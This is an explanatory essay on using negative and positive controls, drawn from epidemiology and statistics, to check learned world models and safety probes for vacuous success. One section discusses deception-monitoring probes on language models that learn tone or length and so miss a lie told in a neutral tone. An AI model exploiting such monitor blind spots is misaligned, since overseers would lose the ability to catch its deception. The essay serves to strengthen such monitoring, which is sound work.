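# Negative controls for learned world models and safety probes

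## How a model can score well without the knowledge it seems to have

A negative control is a test in which a sound method should find nothing. If the method finds something anyway, it has a fault. Chemists, biologists and epidemiologists routinely run such tests. In machine learning, negative controls can be used to check two tools that some safety work now depends on. Learned world models predict what an environment will do next, usually given an agent's action. Probes are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations to read off some property, such as whether a statement is false. Both tools can achieve vacuous success, which means they score well without the information that people take the scores to show.

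### World models and probes

Take a robot arm that has to push a cup to a mark on a table. The robot's camera supplies an observation, an image made of many thousands of pixels. An encoder turns the image into a latent, a much shorter list of numbers that represents the scene. A predictor then takes the latent together with a possible action, say a push of five centimetres to the left, and returns a predicted latent for the next moment. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a paper on robot planning, sets out this chain, which in slightly simplified notation is

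z = E(o),  ẑ′ = P(z, a)

where o is the observation, E the encoder, z the latent, a the action, P the predictor and ẑ′ the predicted next latent. Feeding ẑ′ back into P with a further action gives a prediction two steps ahead, and repeating this gives a rollout. A planner is the program that chooses among actions. It tries many sequences of pushes, makes a rollout for each, compares the final latents with the latent of a picture of the cup on its mark, and picks the sequence that comes closest. Nothing in this loop requires a picture of the future, although some world models do generate video.

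World models are far from perfect simulators, as the survey *World Models* (2026) notes, and their errors compound over long rollouts. Researchers therefore usually judge a world model by whether its rollouts stay stable and help a planner, as well as by how closely it matches recorded data.

To build a probe for the cup example, someone collects a thousand latents, labels each by whether the cup was upright or had tipped over, and fits a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the latent's numbers with a cut-off. If the classifier labels new latents correctly, it is natural to conclude that the latents carry information about tipping. Probes on language models work the same way, but they use the activations that a sentence produces, labelled "true" or "false".

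### What the two scores measure

The usual score for a world model is mean squared error, the average squared distance between the predicted latent and the latent of what really came next:

error = average of ‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖²

where o′ is the observation that followed. The target, E(o′), is itself an output of the model's own encoder, so each model supplies the ruler by which its error is measured. Shrink every latent to a tenth of its size and the error falls a hundredfold, with no prediction any better than before. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) accordingly treats the sizes of these errors as not comparable from one model to another.

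The error can also be high for reasons unrelated to how things move. The same paper changed the colours in a simulated block-pushing task while holding the physical state fixed, and compared the effect with that of giving the model a wrong action. For the world model DINO-WM, a colour change raised the error by 0.0498, while a wrong action that altered the pixels by a matching amount raised it by 0.0031. For a second model, JEPA-WM, the figures were 0.0174 and 0.0028. These increases are measured from separate baselines. In absolute terms, the wrong action gave the higher error, because scenes with movement start from a higher baseline. Still, someone could easily mistake a jump in error caused by a colour change for a sign of surprising physics.

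Researchers usually score probes with a different metric, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives about 0.5. Suppose a lie-detecting probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest statements scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

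When this number is high for the wrong reason, the test data is often the cause. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label, and that on some of them a probe scored almost perfectly after only 32 labelled examples. Such a probe may have learned little more than which words go with each label. AUROC can also mislead when one class greatly outnumbers the other, according to *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, a study of blood tests for a stomach bacterium. If ten messages in 10,000 are lies, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch nine of them but also flag one honest message in a hundred, giving the operator about 100 false alarms and nine correct ones.

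A low AUROC can mislead just as much. Wu and Wei also built a harder dataset of true and false factual statements, on which probes trained with few labels did little better than chance. The probe needed about 8,200 labels to close half the gap between chance and its best attainable error on a language model with half a billion parameters, and about 240 on one with 72 billion. A researcher who stopped at 100 labels could have wrongly concluded that the models held no information about whether the statements were true. Wrong labels also lower the score. If a tenth of the labels in each class are wrong, even a flawless probe has an AUROC of only about 0.9.

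### Three forms of vacuous success

**The prediction does not depend on the action.** A model might predict a city bus's position one second ahead from the bus's current motion and the driver's pedal inputs. On an ordinary route, speed and heading almost completely determine that position, so a model that does not use the pedal inputs can still have a very low error. Such a model predicts the same position for an emergency stop as for full throttle. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that recorded data make it easy to predict well without using the action, because recent motion often reveals the next action (a bus near a stop is already slowing) and because the plausible actions lead to nearly the same next state.

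**The latent has lost the distinctions that matter.** If an encoder gives every image the same latent, the next latent is easy to predict and the squared error above falls to nearly zero, but the latent carries no information about the image. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) notes that training on latent prediction alone leaves this solution open, and designers commonly add a term to the training objective to block it. Losing only some distinctions is harder to notice, because the model can work well until it has to tell apart two images that differ only in what the latent leaves out.

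**The probe reads a confound.** A confound varies along with the property of interest and can produce the same score. Suppose a teacher trains an assistant to spot copied essays, using a pile in which every copied essay is typed and every original is handwritten. The assistant can sort the pile perfectly, including the essays held back for testing, by checking only whether each one is typed. If the whole class types its essays next term, the assistant will label them all as copied.

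These faults can overlap. A fully collapsed latent also makes the predictions action-blind, because the target never changes and the predictor doesn't need the action to match it. But a model's predictions can also fail to depend on what the robot is about to do even when its latent is rich and accurate.

### Where safety work relies on these models

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot sees into actions, and a safety filter checks those actions before they reach the motors. The filter uses a world model to predict the result of a proposed action, applies a classifier trained to recognise danger, and substitutes a fallback action if the danger is too great. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested such a filter on a real robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter was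 supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With a world model trained only on ordinary camera images, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

The ordinary scores had shown little sign of this problem. A probe on the camera-only latents distinguished overheated wax from safe wax with an accuracy of 0.870, but its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes so that guessing scores 0.5, was only 0.626. The ordinary score was even more misleading on a pouring task. On recorded data, the camera-only model's forecasts of safe and unsafe outcomes had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of 0.988, against 0.991 for a model that also had a touch sensor. The researchers then had the arm tip an opaque bottle of rice 50 times with the filter switched off. The camera-only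 model had predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one.

The cause in both tasks was information missing from the image. A camera does not show how hot a pan is, or whether an opaque bottle is full. The experiments therefore do not show a model that ignored its actions. Training a model to reconstruct infrared images still helped. With only camera images as input, that model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though it often intervened earlier than necessary. A filter built on an action-blind model would have a worse problem, because it would forecast the same danger whether the arm lifted the pan or left it, and so would have no basis for choosing between the two actions.

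World models are also used to test robot policies without moving a real robot. In *CTRL-WORLD* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the policy proposes about a second of movement, the world model generates the camera views that would follow, and the policy uses those views to propose its next movement. Instruction-following in these rollouts correlated closely with instruction-following on a real arm, but the world model underestimated how often policies completed their tasks and simulated collisions and sliding objects poorly. *WorldGym* also reports a high correlation between simulated and real success rates.

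Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team extended the idea to safety in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team adapted a video generator to robot data and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but it underestimated their success rates and sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. The team then edited hazards into the scenes. One simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. Both behaviours recurred when the team staged the scenes with real props.

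The rankings are good evidence that the simulator doesn't ignore actions entirely, since if it did, its predictions could not separate good policies from bad ones. They are weaker evidence about rare accidents. Staging a predicted accident with props can expose a false alarm, but it cannot reveal accidents the simulator failed to predict. If the simulator's predictions drifted toward the typical outcome in its training data, it would show a dangerous policy finishing its task without an accident, and the developers would discover the danger only after putting the policy on a robot near people.

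Wu and Wei describe probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time, partly because probes read activations that the model computes anyway and so need almost no extra computation. Wu and Wei's datasets include true and false statements, and conversations in which an assistant agrees with a user's false claim. A deception monitor applies the same technique to a more ambitious task, flagging when a model says something it represents as untrue. If the probe has instead learned tone, topic or length, as deception probes have tended to do, the monitor will miss a lie told in a neutral tone. The damage is greatest where the operator has dropped other checks because the monitor was in place.

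### Negative and positive controls

Laboratories dealt with this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Before trusting a measurement of lead in drinking water, a chemist runs pure water through the same glassware, reagents and instrument. This is a negative control, a run of the full procedure without the ingredient it is meant to detect. If the instrument still reports lead, the lead came from the procedure. The chemist also adds a known amount of lead to a sample and checks that the reading rises by about that much. A rise of 85 to 115 percent of the added amount is generally acceptable. This is a positive control, a test with a known effect or a known fault, which shows that the method can detect it. Both controls are needed because a broken instrument that always reads zero would pass the pure-water test.

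*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for drugs against biofilm, the protective layer that some bacteria grow. Each test plate has wells with candidate compounds, wells with an antibiotic known to block the biofilm completely, and wells with no compound, where the film should grow freely. If either set of control wells gives an unexpected result, the results for the candidates may be unreliable. The paper also describes a brain-stimulation study in which the response accuracy of some volunteers changed significantly even though they received no stimulation. Something other than the stimulation could evidently change that score, so the treated volunteers' gains had to be interpreted with caution.

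A negative control for a world model removes whatever the claim about the model depends on. If the claim is that the model has learned what actions do, the tester can replace the true actions with actions from unrelated examples. Any accuracy that came from the true actions should then disappear. If the error hardly changes, the model was getting little accuracy from them. The matching positive control is a model deliberately built to ignore its actions. If this model passes the check, a pass is no evidence that any other model uses its actions.

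## Choosing a control by the rules of epidemiology

An epidemiologist studying a vaccine cannot prepare a group of people who match the vaccinated in everything but the injection, the way a chemist can prepare a sample that contains no lead. The nearest substitute is a comparison in the medical records where the vaccine could not have made a difference. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen set out rules for finding such comparisons in 2010. Their paper popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026). The rules carry over to learned models because in a robot's recordings, as in medical records, someone chose each action for a reason that may also have affected what happened next.

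### Placebo outcomes and placebo exposures

A placebo outcome is one that the exposure cannot affect, and a placebo exposure is one that cannot affect the outcome. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes and exposures. The researcher repeats the analysis with one of them in place of the real outcome or exposure. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) gives examples for a study of whether the influenza vaccine prevents hospital admission for influenza in older people. Admission for an injury can serve as a placebo outcome, since the vaccine does not prevent injuries. A history of annual check-ups can serve as a placebo exposure, since check-ups are unlikely to affect who goes to hospital with influenza.

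Because a missing causal link is not enough to make a control useful, Lipsitch and colleagues added the shared-bias condition, which requires that whatever distorts the real comparison also distorts the comparison with the control. The last digit of a patient's phone number has no causal link to vaccination, but a researcher who found no association between the two would learn nothing. Injuries meet the condition, at least roughly, because people who look after their health are probably both more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to get hurt.

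In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, care for one's health has arrows to both vaccination and admission for influenza. The arrow from vaccination to admission for influenza represents the effect the researcher wants to measure. Even without that arrow, vaccinated people would have fewer influenza admissions, because care for one's health affects both vaccination and admission. Admission for injury has an arrow from care for one's health but none from vaccination. If vaccinated people have fewer injury admissions, the association must come from their care for their health, which probably distorts the influenza result as well.

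Shi and colleagues state the conditions formally. Write A for the exposure, Y for the outcome, X for the confounders that appear in the records and U for those that do not. Y(a) is the outcome that a person would have under exposure a. A placebo outcome W and a placebo exposure V then satisfy

W(a) = W for every a,  and  W ⊥ A | U, X

Y(a, v) = Y(a) for every v,  and  V ⊥ Y(a) | U, X

The equalities express the absent causal path, meaning that changing the exposure would not change W, and changing V would not change Y. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people who are alike in". So among people with the same U and X, the exposure carries no information about W. Under the shared-bias condition, W must also vary with U among people alike in X, and V must vary with U among people alike in X and A. No test on the data can confirm all these conditions without further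 assumptions, so the researcher has to argue for them from knowledge of the subject.

### Fewer deaths before the influenza season

Many observational studies had reported that vaccinated older people were much less likely than unvaccinated ones to die or go to hospital during the influenza season. To check this, Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. They made the same comparison in the weeks before each season, when little virus circulates. The vaccine has almost nothing to prevent then, so death in that period is a placebo outcome. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

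| | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

The vaccine appeared to protect people most before the virus arrived, whereas a vaccine that worked should have lowered the risk most while the virus was circulating. Jackson and colleagues concluded that healthier people were more likely to get the vaccine, and that this bias was large enough to explain all of the apparent benefit during the season.

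A vaccine with no effect can produce such a figure. Suppose a town has 8,000 robust and 2,000 frail older people, and 70 percent of the robust and 30 percent of the frail get vaccinated. Before the season, 0.5 percent of the robust and 5 percent of the frail die. That makes 58 deaths among 6,200 vaccinated people and 82 among 3,800 unvaccinated people, a relative risk of 0.43.

The figures after the season show that the gap narrowed over time. On a ratio scale, the midpoint between the relative risks of death before and after the season is 0.54, and the figure during the season was 0.56. For pneumonia, the midpoint is 0.83, and the figure was 0.82. This rough calculation assumes that the bias faded at a steady rate. If it did, it would have produced about the same numbers as Jackson and colleagues found, even if the vaccine had no effect.

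Adjusting for the diagnoses in each person's records, the usual remedy, moved the estimates further from 1 in every period. A companion study, described in the University of Bristol press release *Benefits of flu vaccine substantially overestimated says study*, suggests why. Researchers read the medical records of 252 older people who had died during an influenza season and 572 of similar age for comparison. People who needed help to walk or bathe were more likely to die and less likely to get the vaccine, and diagnosis codes may not capture that kind of frailty. The press release cautions that the results do not show the vaccine to be useless, only that these comparisons could not show how much it helped.

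Shi and colleagues report that vaccinated people also had a lower risk of admission for injury, with a relative risk of 0.83, almost the same as the 0.82 for pneumonia during the season. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* followed about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, Canada, over six seasons and again found that the apparent benefit was highest before the season and that adjustment only increased it. *Assessing Residual Bias in Estimating Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (2019) reduced the bias by comparing people who had received a high-dose vaccine with people who had received the standard one, since both groups had chosen to get vaccinated. The relative risk moved to 0.89, with a confidence interval that included 1.

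### Where to look for candidates

Time is the most dependable source of controls, because the future cannot affect the past. For instance, researchers studying air pollution and asthma have used next week's pollution as a placebo exposure. Distance can also provide controls. One of the asthma studies that Shi and colleagues review used pollution in a distant city. Researchers studying sigmoidoscopy, which examines the lower colon with a flexible tube, used deaths from tumours higher in the colon, beyond the tube's reach, as a placebo outcome.

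A researcher can also pick an outcome with a different mechanism, such as appendicitis in a study of air pollution and asthma, or leave out an essential ingredient of the exposure. *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of the second method from a California beach. Among swimmers who swallowed water, the odds of diarrhoea rose by a factor of 1.74 for each tenfold increase in faecal bacteria in the sea. Among people who were on the beach the same day but stayed out of the water, the factor was 1.00. Something else about dirty-water days, such as the food on sale, is therefore unlikely to have caused the illness.

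Rare events make poor controls even when they meet both conditions. If only five people in a study break a hip, a large bias can go undetected.

### Selection, measurement and detection

Arnold and colleagues extended negative controls to selection bias and measurement bias. Selection bias arises when entry into the data depends both on the exposure, or a cause of it, and on the outcome, or a cause of it. Measurement bias arises when errors in recording either the exposure or the outcome depend on the other. The shared-bias condition still applies, but the control now has to go through the same selection or measurement as the variable it replaces.

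Researchers in Haiti measured how well a cholera vaccine worked by recruiting patients who came to treatment centres with diarrhoea. Vaccinated people might have been more or less likely to come, so the researchers also tested whether the vaccine was associated with diarrhoea from other causes. Those patients come to the same centres, but a cholera vaccine cannot prevent their illness. The vaccine appeared to cut cholera by 58 percent and had no association with the other diarrhoea, so selection was less likely to explain the result. In a study of multiple sclerosis, researchers suspected that patients remembered childhood illnesses better than healthy people did, so they also asked about broken arms, concussions and tonsillectomies. Patients reported these more often too, which cast doubt on their answers about infections.

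Detection bias, a common form of measurement bias, occurs when knowing who received a treatment changes how hard someone looks for the outcome. It could easily affect probes if the people who label conversations know which ones came from a model instructed to lie. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, argue that a control for this bias must be detected in the same way as the real outcome. Symptomatic influenza is a good control for symptomatic covid-19 because both cause fever and cough, which lead patients to the same clinic and often to tests for both diseases. High blood pressure is a poor control because a cough is not a reason to measure it.

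Two of their examples come from published studies. The first concerned a drug that raises potassium in the blood. Patients who stay on it have more blood tests, so doctors find more cases of high potassium, which usually has no symptoms. The researchers used bone fractures as the control, but fractures bring patients to hospital with or without a blood test, so they could not have revealed the bias. Cholesterol or liver tests would have been better. The second study linked statins to diabetes and used peptic ulcers as the control. Doctors usually find ulcers because they cause pain. They find some diabetes because it causes thirst and weight loss, but routine screening finds much of the rest, so Núñez and Matthews judge the control only partly effective.

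Arnold and colleagues view peptic ulcers more favourably as a control in a study of statins and diabetes. The concern there was that, because statins prevent deaths from heart disease, more people at high risk of diabetes might have survived in the treated group to be diagnosed. Ulcers plausibly share some risk factors with diabetes, which makes them a reasonable control for that bias. A control's usefulness also depends on the study's design. Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, discuss hip fractures as a control for the pandemic's disruption of hospitals. This control was useful in a study that compared each person before and after a covid-19 vaccination, but would have been uninformative in one that compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people on the same dates, because the disruption would have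 affected both groups equally.

### Fixing the controls in advance

A researcher who tries twenty controls and publishes only the three that passed can make an unsound result look sound. In *Prespecified Falsification End Points*, Prasad and Jena (2013) proposed that researchers choose three or four implausible effects before the analysis, preferably involving common conditions, and test for them with the same statistical methods as the main claim. They called these effects falsification end points.

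Prasad and Jena's main example is a family of drugs that reduce stomach acid. Several studies had linked these drugs to pneumonia, and the link was plausible because less acid may let bacteria grow. But people on the drugs also had more chest pain, urinary infections, osteoarthritis, rheumatoid arthritis flare-ups and deep vein blood clots. A drug is unlikely to cause all of these by reducing acid, so Prasad and Jena considered the pneumonia claim unlikely too. They also describe studies of whether obesity and smoking spread between friends. Other researchers found that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread in the same way.

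Prasad and Jena also recommended positive controls, which they call verification analyses. A study that claims to find a new side effect of a drug should be able to find the known ones in the same data.

Bots and colleagues turned this advice and later work into a procedure for choosing, running and reporting a control:

1. Name the bias that the control is meant to detect, and the direction in which it would push the result.
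2. List candidates with no causal link to the exposure (for a placebo outcome) or to the outcome (for a placebo exposure). Earlier studies, published lists and automated searches can all supply candidates, but someone should check them by hand.
3. For each candidate, list the causes of bias that it shares with the variable it would replace. Decide beforehand how much overlap is enough.
4. Check that the candidate is common enough, that the data record it well, and that it suits the design of the study.
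5. Write down what will count as a null result and how to interpret it.
6. Repeat the main analysis with the control in place of the real variable.
7. Report why the study needed a control, why this one was suitable, which assumptions it rests on, and whether there was enough data to find a bias.

Researchers often leave out the most important parts. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which 43.5 percent did not specify the type of bias at issue. Only 4.3 percent explained why the control should share it. With several controls, Bots and colleagues suggest ranking them by reliability before seeing any results, because averaging a control that errs upwards with one that errs downwards can give a false appearance of no bias. (A separate method, calibration, uses dozens of controls to estimate how large the errors tend to be.)

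### The same rules for a learned model

For a world model, the exposure is the robot's action and the outcome is what happens next. For a probe, the exposure is the property that the label records, such as whether a statement is false, and the outcome is the network's activations as the probe measures them. The table lists three controls alongside the influenza example.

| Control | Exposure | Outcome | Shared bias | Absent causal path |
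|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths before the influenza season (placebo outcome) | Vaccination | Death before the virus arrives | Healthier people get vaccinated | The vaccine has no virus to protect against |
| Action shuffle (placebo exposure) | An action from an unrelated recording | The next state in this recording | The next state is easy to guess from the current one | That action never touched this scene |
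| A part of the scene the action cannot move (placebo outcome) | The robot's own action | Predicted change in a box beyond the arm's reach | Coincidences in the recordings, such as an operator who pushes left only in the mornings | The arm cannot touch the box |
| Placebo label for a probe (placebo exposure) | An arbitrary label that the tester assigns | The probe's score on the activations | The probe can memorise examples | The network never had access to the label |

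A sound model gives a different null result in each row. In an action shuffle, the model should be no more accurate with the shuffled action than with no action. For the box, it should make the same prediction whichever way the arm moves. A probe should do no better than chance on new examples with a random label.

The criteria for a good control also help decide how to shuffle the actions. The borrowed action must be unrelated to the true one, so it should not come from the same recording a tenth of a second later, when a smoothly moving arm is still doing almost the same thing. Trang and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medicine, where a placebo exposure can appear to have an effect because it is correlated with the real one. The borrowed action should also look like an ordinary action, because random numbers could raise the error merely by being unlike the model's training data.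 Finally, the recorded actions have to vary enough. If the arm stands still in nine frames out of ten, most swaps replace one zero with another, and even a perfect model will appear not to use its actions.

A box beyond the robot arm's reach serves as a negative control in the same way as a tumour beyond the reach of the tube. The camera must be fixed, and the arm must not pass in front of the box or cast a shadow on it. Otherwise the arm's action does change how the box appears in the image.

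Safety can depend on whether a control shares the bias. Suppose the operators who recorded the training data moved a cup quickly only when it was empty, and the camera could not see inside. A model trained on these recordings would learn that fast movements do not cause spills, just as the vaccine appeared to prevent deaths in the autumn. The box on the shelf would not expose this fault, because the cup's contents do not affect the box. A scale under the cup would expose it if the tester compared the readings taken just before each movement. A movement cannot change an earlier weight, so if the cups that were moved quickly were already lighter, something other than speed could explain why they did not spill.

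The same limit applies to a placebo label. A random label can show that a probe memorises its examples, but not that a lie detector has learned to recognise a nervous tone, because the label is unrelated to tone. Detecting that fault requires a label that varies with tone but not with honesty.

### Where the analogy fails

Epidemiologists rely on placebo outcomes and exposures largely because they cannot assign people to smoke or to breathe dirty air. Hunter and colleagues define controls for experiments, where the researcher sets the treatment, and they note that measuring its effect is hard because we can observe each person's outcome only under the treatment that person received. If someone drank coffee this morning, we cannot also observe what decaf would have done. A person testing a world model faces neither limit. They can feed it one latent with a hundred different actions and compare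 the predictions, with nothing else changed. There is no hidden U in that comparison, so they can measure directly whether the predictions depend on the action.

But a model can depend on its actions and still be wrong about their effects. The model in the cup example responds to speed, but its response is wrong because the operators' choices confounded the recordings. Feeding it more actions would only reproduce the mistake. To find the mistake, someone has to move full cups quickly on a real robot or in a trusted simulator or, failing that, use the methods of epidemiology. Testers have less freedom with probes, because rewriting an honest statement as a lie usually changes its words and perhaps its length and tone.

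Intervening can also create impossible cases, whereas medical records describe real patients. A shuffled action may be impossible in its new scene, such as an instruction to let go of a cup that the gripper never held. A jump in error on such a pair may reflect only how odd the pair is, so it is safer to borrow actions from scenes that resemble the one under test.

### What a passed control excludes

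Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, caution that passing a negative control may give false assurance. Two biases in opposite directions can cancel out. A study with little data can miss a bias, and no amount of data can prove that an association is exactly zero. A bias too small to notice in the control could also accompany a large one in the real comparison, because the two need not be the same size.

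Arnold and colleagues report that, in a trial in Bangladesh, safe water storage and chlorination cut diarrhoea in children by 36 percent, according to their carers. The carers knew they had received help and might have reported less illness to please the investigators. The investigators therefore also asked about skin rashes and ear infections, which clean water should not prevent, and found no reduction. This makes it unlikely that carers were underreporting illness in general. But if they understood that clean water was supposed to prevent diarrhoea and not ear infections, they could have underreported only diarrhoea, and the control would not have detected it.

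The objection is correct, but it applies to a stronger claim than a careful researcher would make. Passing a negative control is evidence against only the biases that the control shares with the real comparison, and only if there was enough data to reveal them. Bots and colleagues therefore recommend weighing a control together with the other evidence. Arnold and colleagues consider a failed control always a cause for concern, but Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that the bias may affect only the control, or be too small in the real comparison to matter.

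Testers of learned models can answer part of the objection by experiment. They can train a second model on recordings with a deliberate flaw, such as fast movements only for empty cups, and check whether the control detects it. By varying how often the recordings break the pattern, they can also measure how strong a bias must be for the control to detect it. Such positive controls are also useful because, as Bots and colleagues note, negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that hide a real effect, such as misclassified data. For example, a probe trained on badly labelled examples may score near 0.5 on both the real label and a random one. The negative control would pass, and only a test with a property the network is known to represent would show that the probe could not have found anything.

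## Setting the pass mark and reading the result

Suppose shuffling the actions given to a world model raises its error by 4 percent. The team can settle whether that shows the model uses its actions only if they agreed beforehand how large a rise would count. Otherwise, colleagues can call the same rise proof or negligible, depending on whether they want to use the model or distrust it.

*Objective study validity diagnostics* (Conover, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in medical research. Researchers who check their assumptions rarely say in advance what would count as a failure, so they can excuse a failed check when the main result is attractive. The paper proposes interpreting the checks before seeing the main result, or keeping that result hidden unless every check passes. A robotics team could do the same by running the controls on a new model before anyone sees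 how well it plans.

### The permutation test

A single shuffle can give a high or low score by luck. A permutation test repeats the shuffle many times to measure how high the score gets when the link being tested is broken.

1. Fix the whole analysis in writing and compute the real score. Higher must mean better, so for a world model use the error with a minus sign.
2. Shuffle the labels or actions among the examples and leave everything else alone.
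3. Rerun the whole analysis on the shuffled data and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

If three of 200 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real score, p is 4/201, or about 0.02. If none are, p is 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest value 200 shuffles can give.

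The formula adds 1 because the real arrangement is one of the possible arrangements. If the actions made no difference, the real score would be equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it would rank first by chance once in 201 times. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that simply dividing the count by B can produce false positives that no correction for multiple tests would remove. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof and the conditions under which the formula is exact.

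Using few shuffles makes the test weaker but not invalid. Someone who tests 40 layers of a network and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 40 needs a p-value of 0.00125 or lower, which requires at least 799 shuffles.

Step 3 has to include every choice that depended on the labels. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health data with no real effect, picked the best of eight classifiers, and then ran the shuffles on the winner alone. At a threshold of 5 percent, the test gave a false positive 24 percent of the time. When Alve repeated the choice of classifier within each shuffle, the rate was 4 percent. Similarly, a tester who picked whichever saved version of a world model showed the largest action effect has to pick again after every shuffle, unless the final test uses fresh data.

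### Examples that come in groups

Forty robot recordings of 500 frames each contain 20,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of independent examples is closer to 40. Alve's simulations had the same problem, with 8 to 30 similar records per person and no real effect. A test that treated every record as independent gave false positives in 70 to 80 percent of the simulated studies, and adding more people did not lower that rate. A permutation test that gave all of a person's records the same shuffled label gave false positives in 2.5 to 10 percent.

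The right shuffle depends on where the label varies. If the label is the same throughout a recording, such as whether the cup was full, all the frames in that recording must get the same new label. If every group contains both labels, as when each statement has a true and a false version, the tester can swap labels within each group. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls these two cases whole-block and within-block exchangeability. For actions, the tester can swap entire sequences between recordings of the same length, which keeps the arm's movement smooth.

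Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, applied a variant to language model activations. Their 144 training prompts came from 18 scenarios. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew one random rule per scenario for exchanging the labels, applied it to all of that scenario's prompts, and refitted the classifier. They had fixed the layer and the classifier's settings beforehand, so they didn't need to select them again in each run.

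In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) give an example of how ignoring groups can produce false findings. Their brain scans came from about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. When they shuffled everyone freely, the thickness or area of four small regions appeared to be related to height, weight or body mass index. All four results disappeared when they allowed only shuffles that preserved the family structure. In simulations, these restricted shuffles were slightly worse at finding real effects.

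Grouping also limits how low p can go. There are 252 ways to divide ten recordings into two labelled sets of five, so p cannot fall below about 0.004, however many frames each recording has. With three recordings in each set, there are 20 ways, and the lowest possible p is 0.05.

### When "not significant" is not "no effect"

A permutation test can show that an effect is probably real. On a negative control, the tester usually needs to show that an effect is absent or too small to matter. A high p-value does not show this, because it may only mean that there was too little data.

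*Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* (Chiang, Chiang and Koo, 2026) compares three ways of identifying women with breast cancer in medical records: one diagnosis code, two codes within 90 days, or a code plus treatment. It uses appendicitis as a placebo outcome. Each hazard ratio below is the rate of appendicitis in one group divided by the rate in the other, so 1 means no difference. The last column uses a margin of 0.80 to 1.25, chosen here for illustration.

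| Comparison | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Significant on its own? | Interval inside 0.80–1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two codes against one, up to 1 year | 1.15 (0.96–1.37) | No | No |
| Two codes against one, up to 5 years | 1.11 (1.03–1.21) | Yes | Yes |
| Code plus treatment against two codes, up to 5 years | 0.99 (0.91–1.08) | No | Yes |

The one-year estimate is further from 1 than the five-year estimate for the same comparison, but only the five-year estimate is statistically significant. The five-year estimate has a narrower interval because it is based on 2,476 cases of appendicitis instead of 511. A tester who accepted any nonsignificant result would pass the one-year estimate, which has less data and a larger apparent bias.

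An equivalence test avoids this by passing the control only if the whole confidence interval lies inside a margin stated in advance. If the interval lies wholly outside the margin, the control has failed. If it crosses an edge of the margin, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more data. The standard version uses a 90 percent interval, so a control whose true effect is at the edge of the margin has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The 95 percent intervals in the table are stricter.

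The margin should depend on the size of the claimed effect. In the same study, women with two codes had a five-year death rate 1.13 times that of women with one. A bias as large as the appendicitis result suggests, 1.11, could explain most of that difference. A margin that extends to 1.25 is therefore much too wide for this claim. A margin of 0.95 to 1.05 would be more suitable, but none of the three intervals would fit inside it.

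For a world model, the margin can be based on the decision the model supports. Suppose a planner treats a one-centimetre movement as important, and the control is a box beyond the arm's reach. The team might allow the box's predicted position to differ by at most 2 millimetres between a left push and a right push. An interval for this difference of −0.5 to 1.2 millimetres passes, 3 to 5 fails, and −4 to 5 is inconclusive. The interval should reflect variation between recordings.

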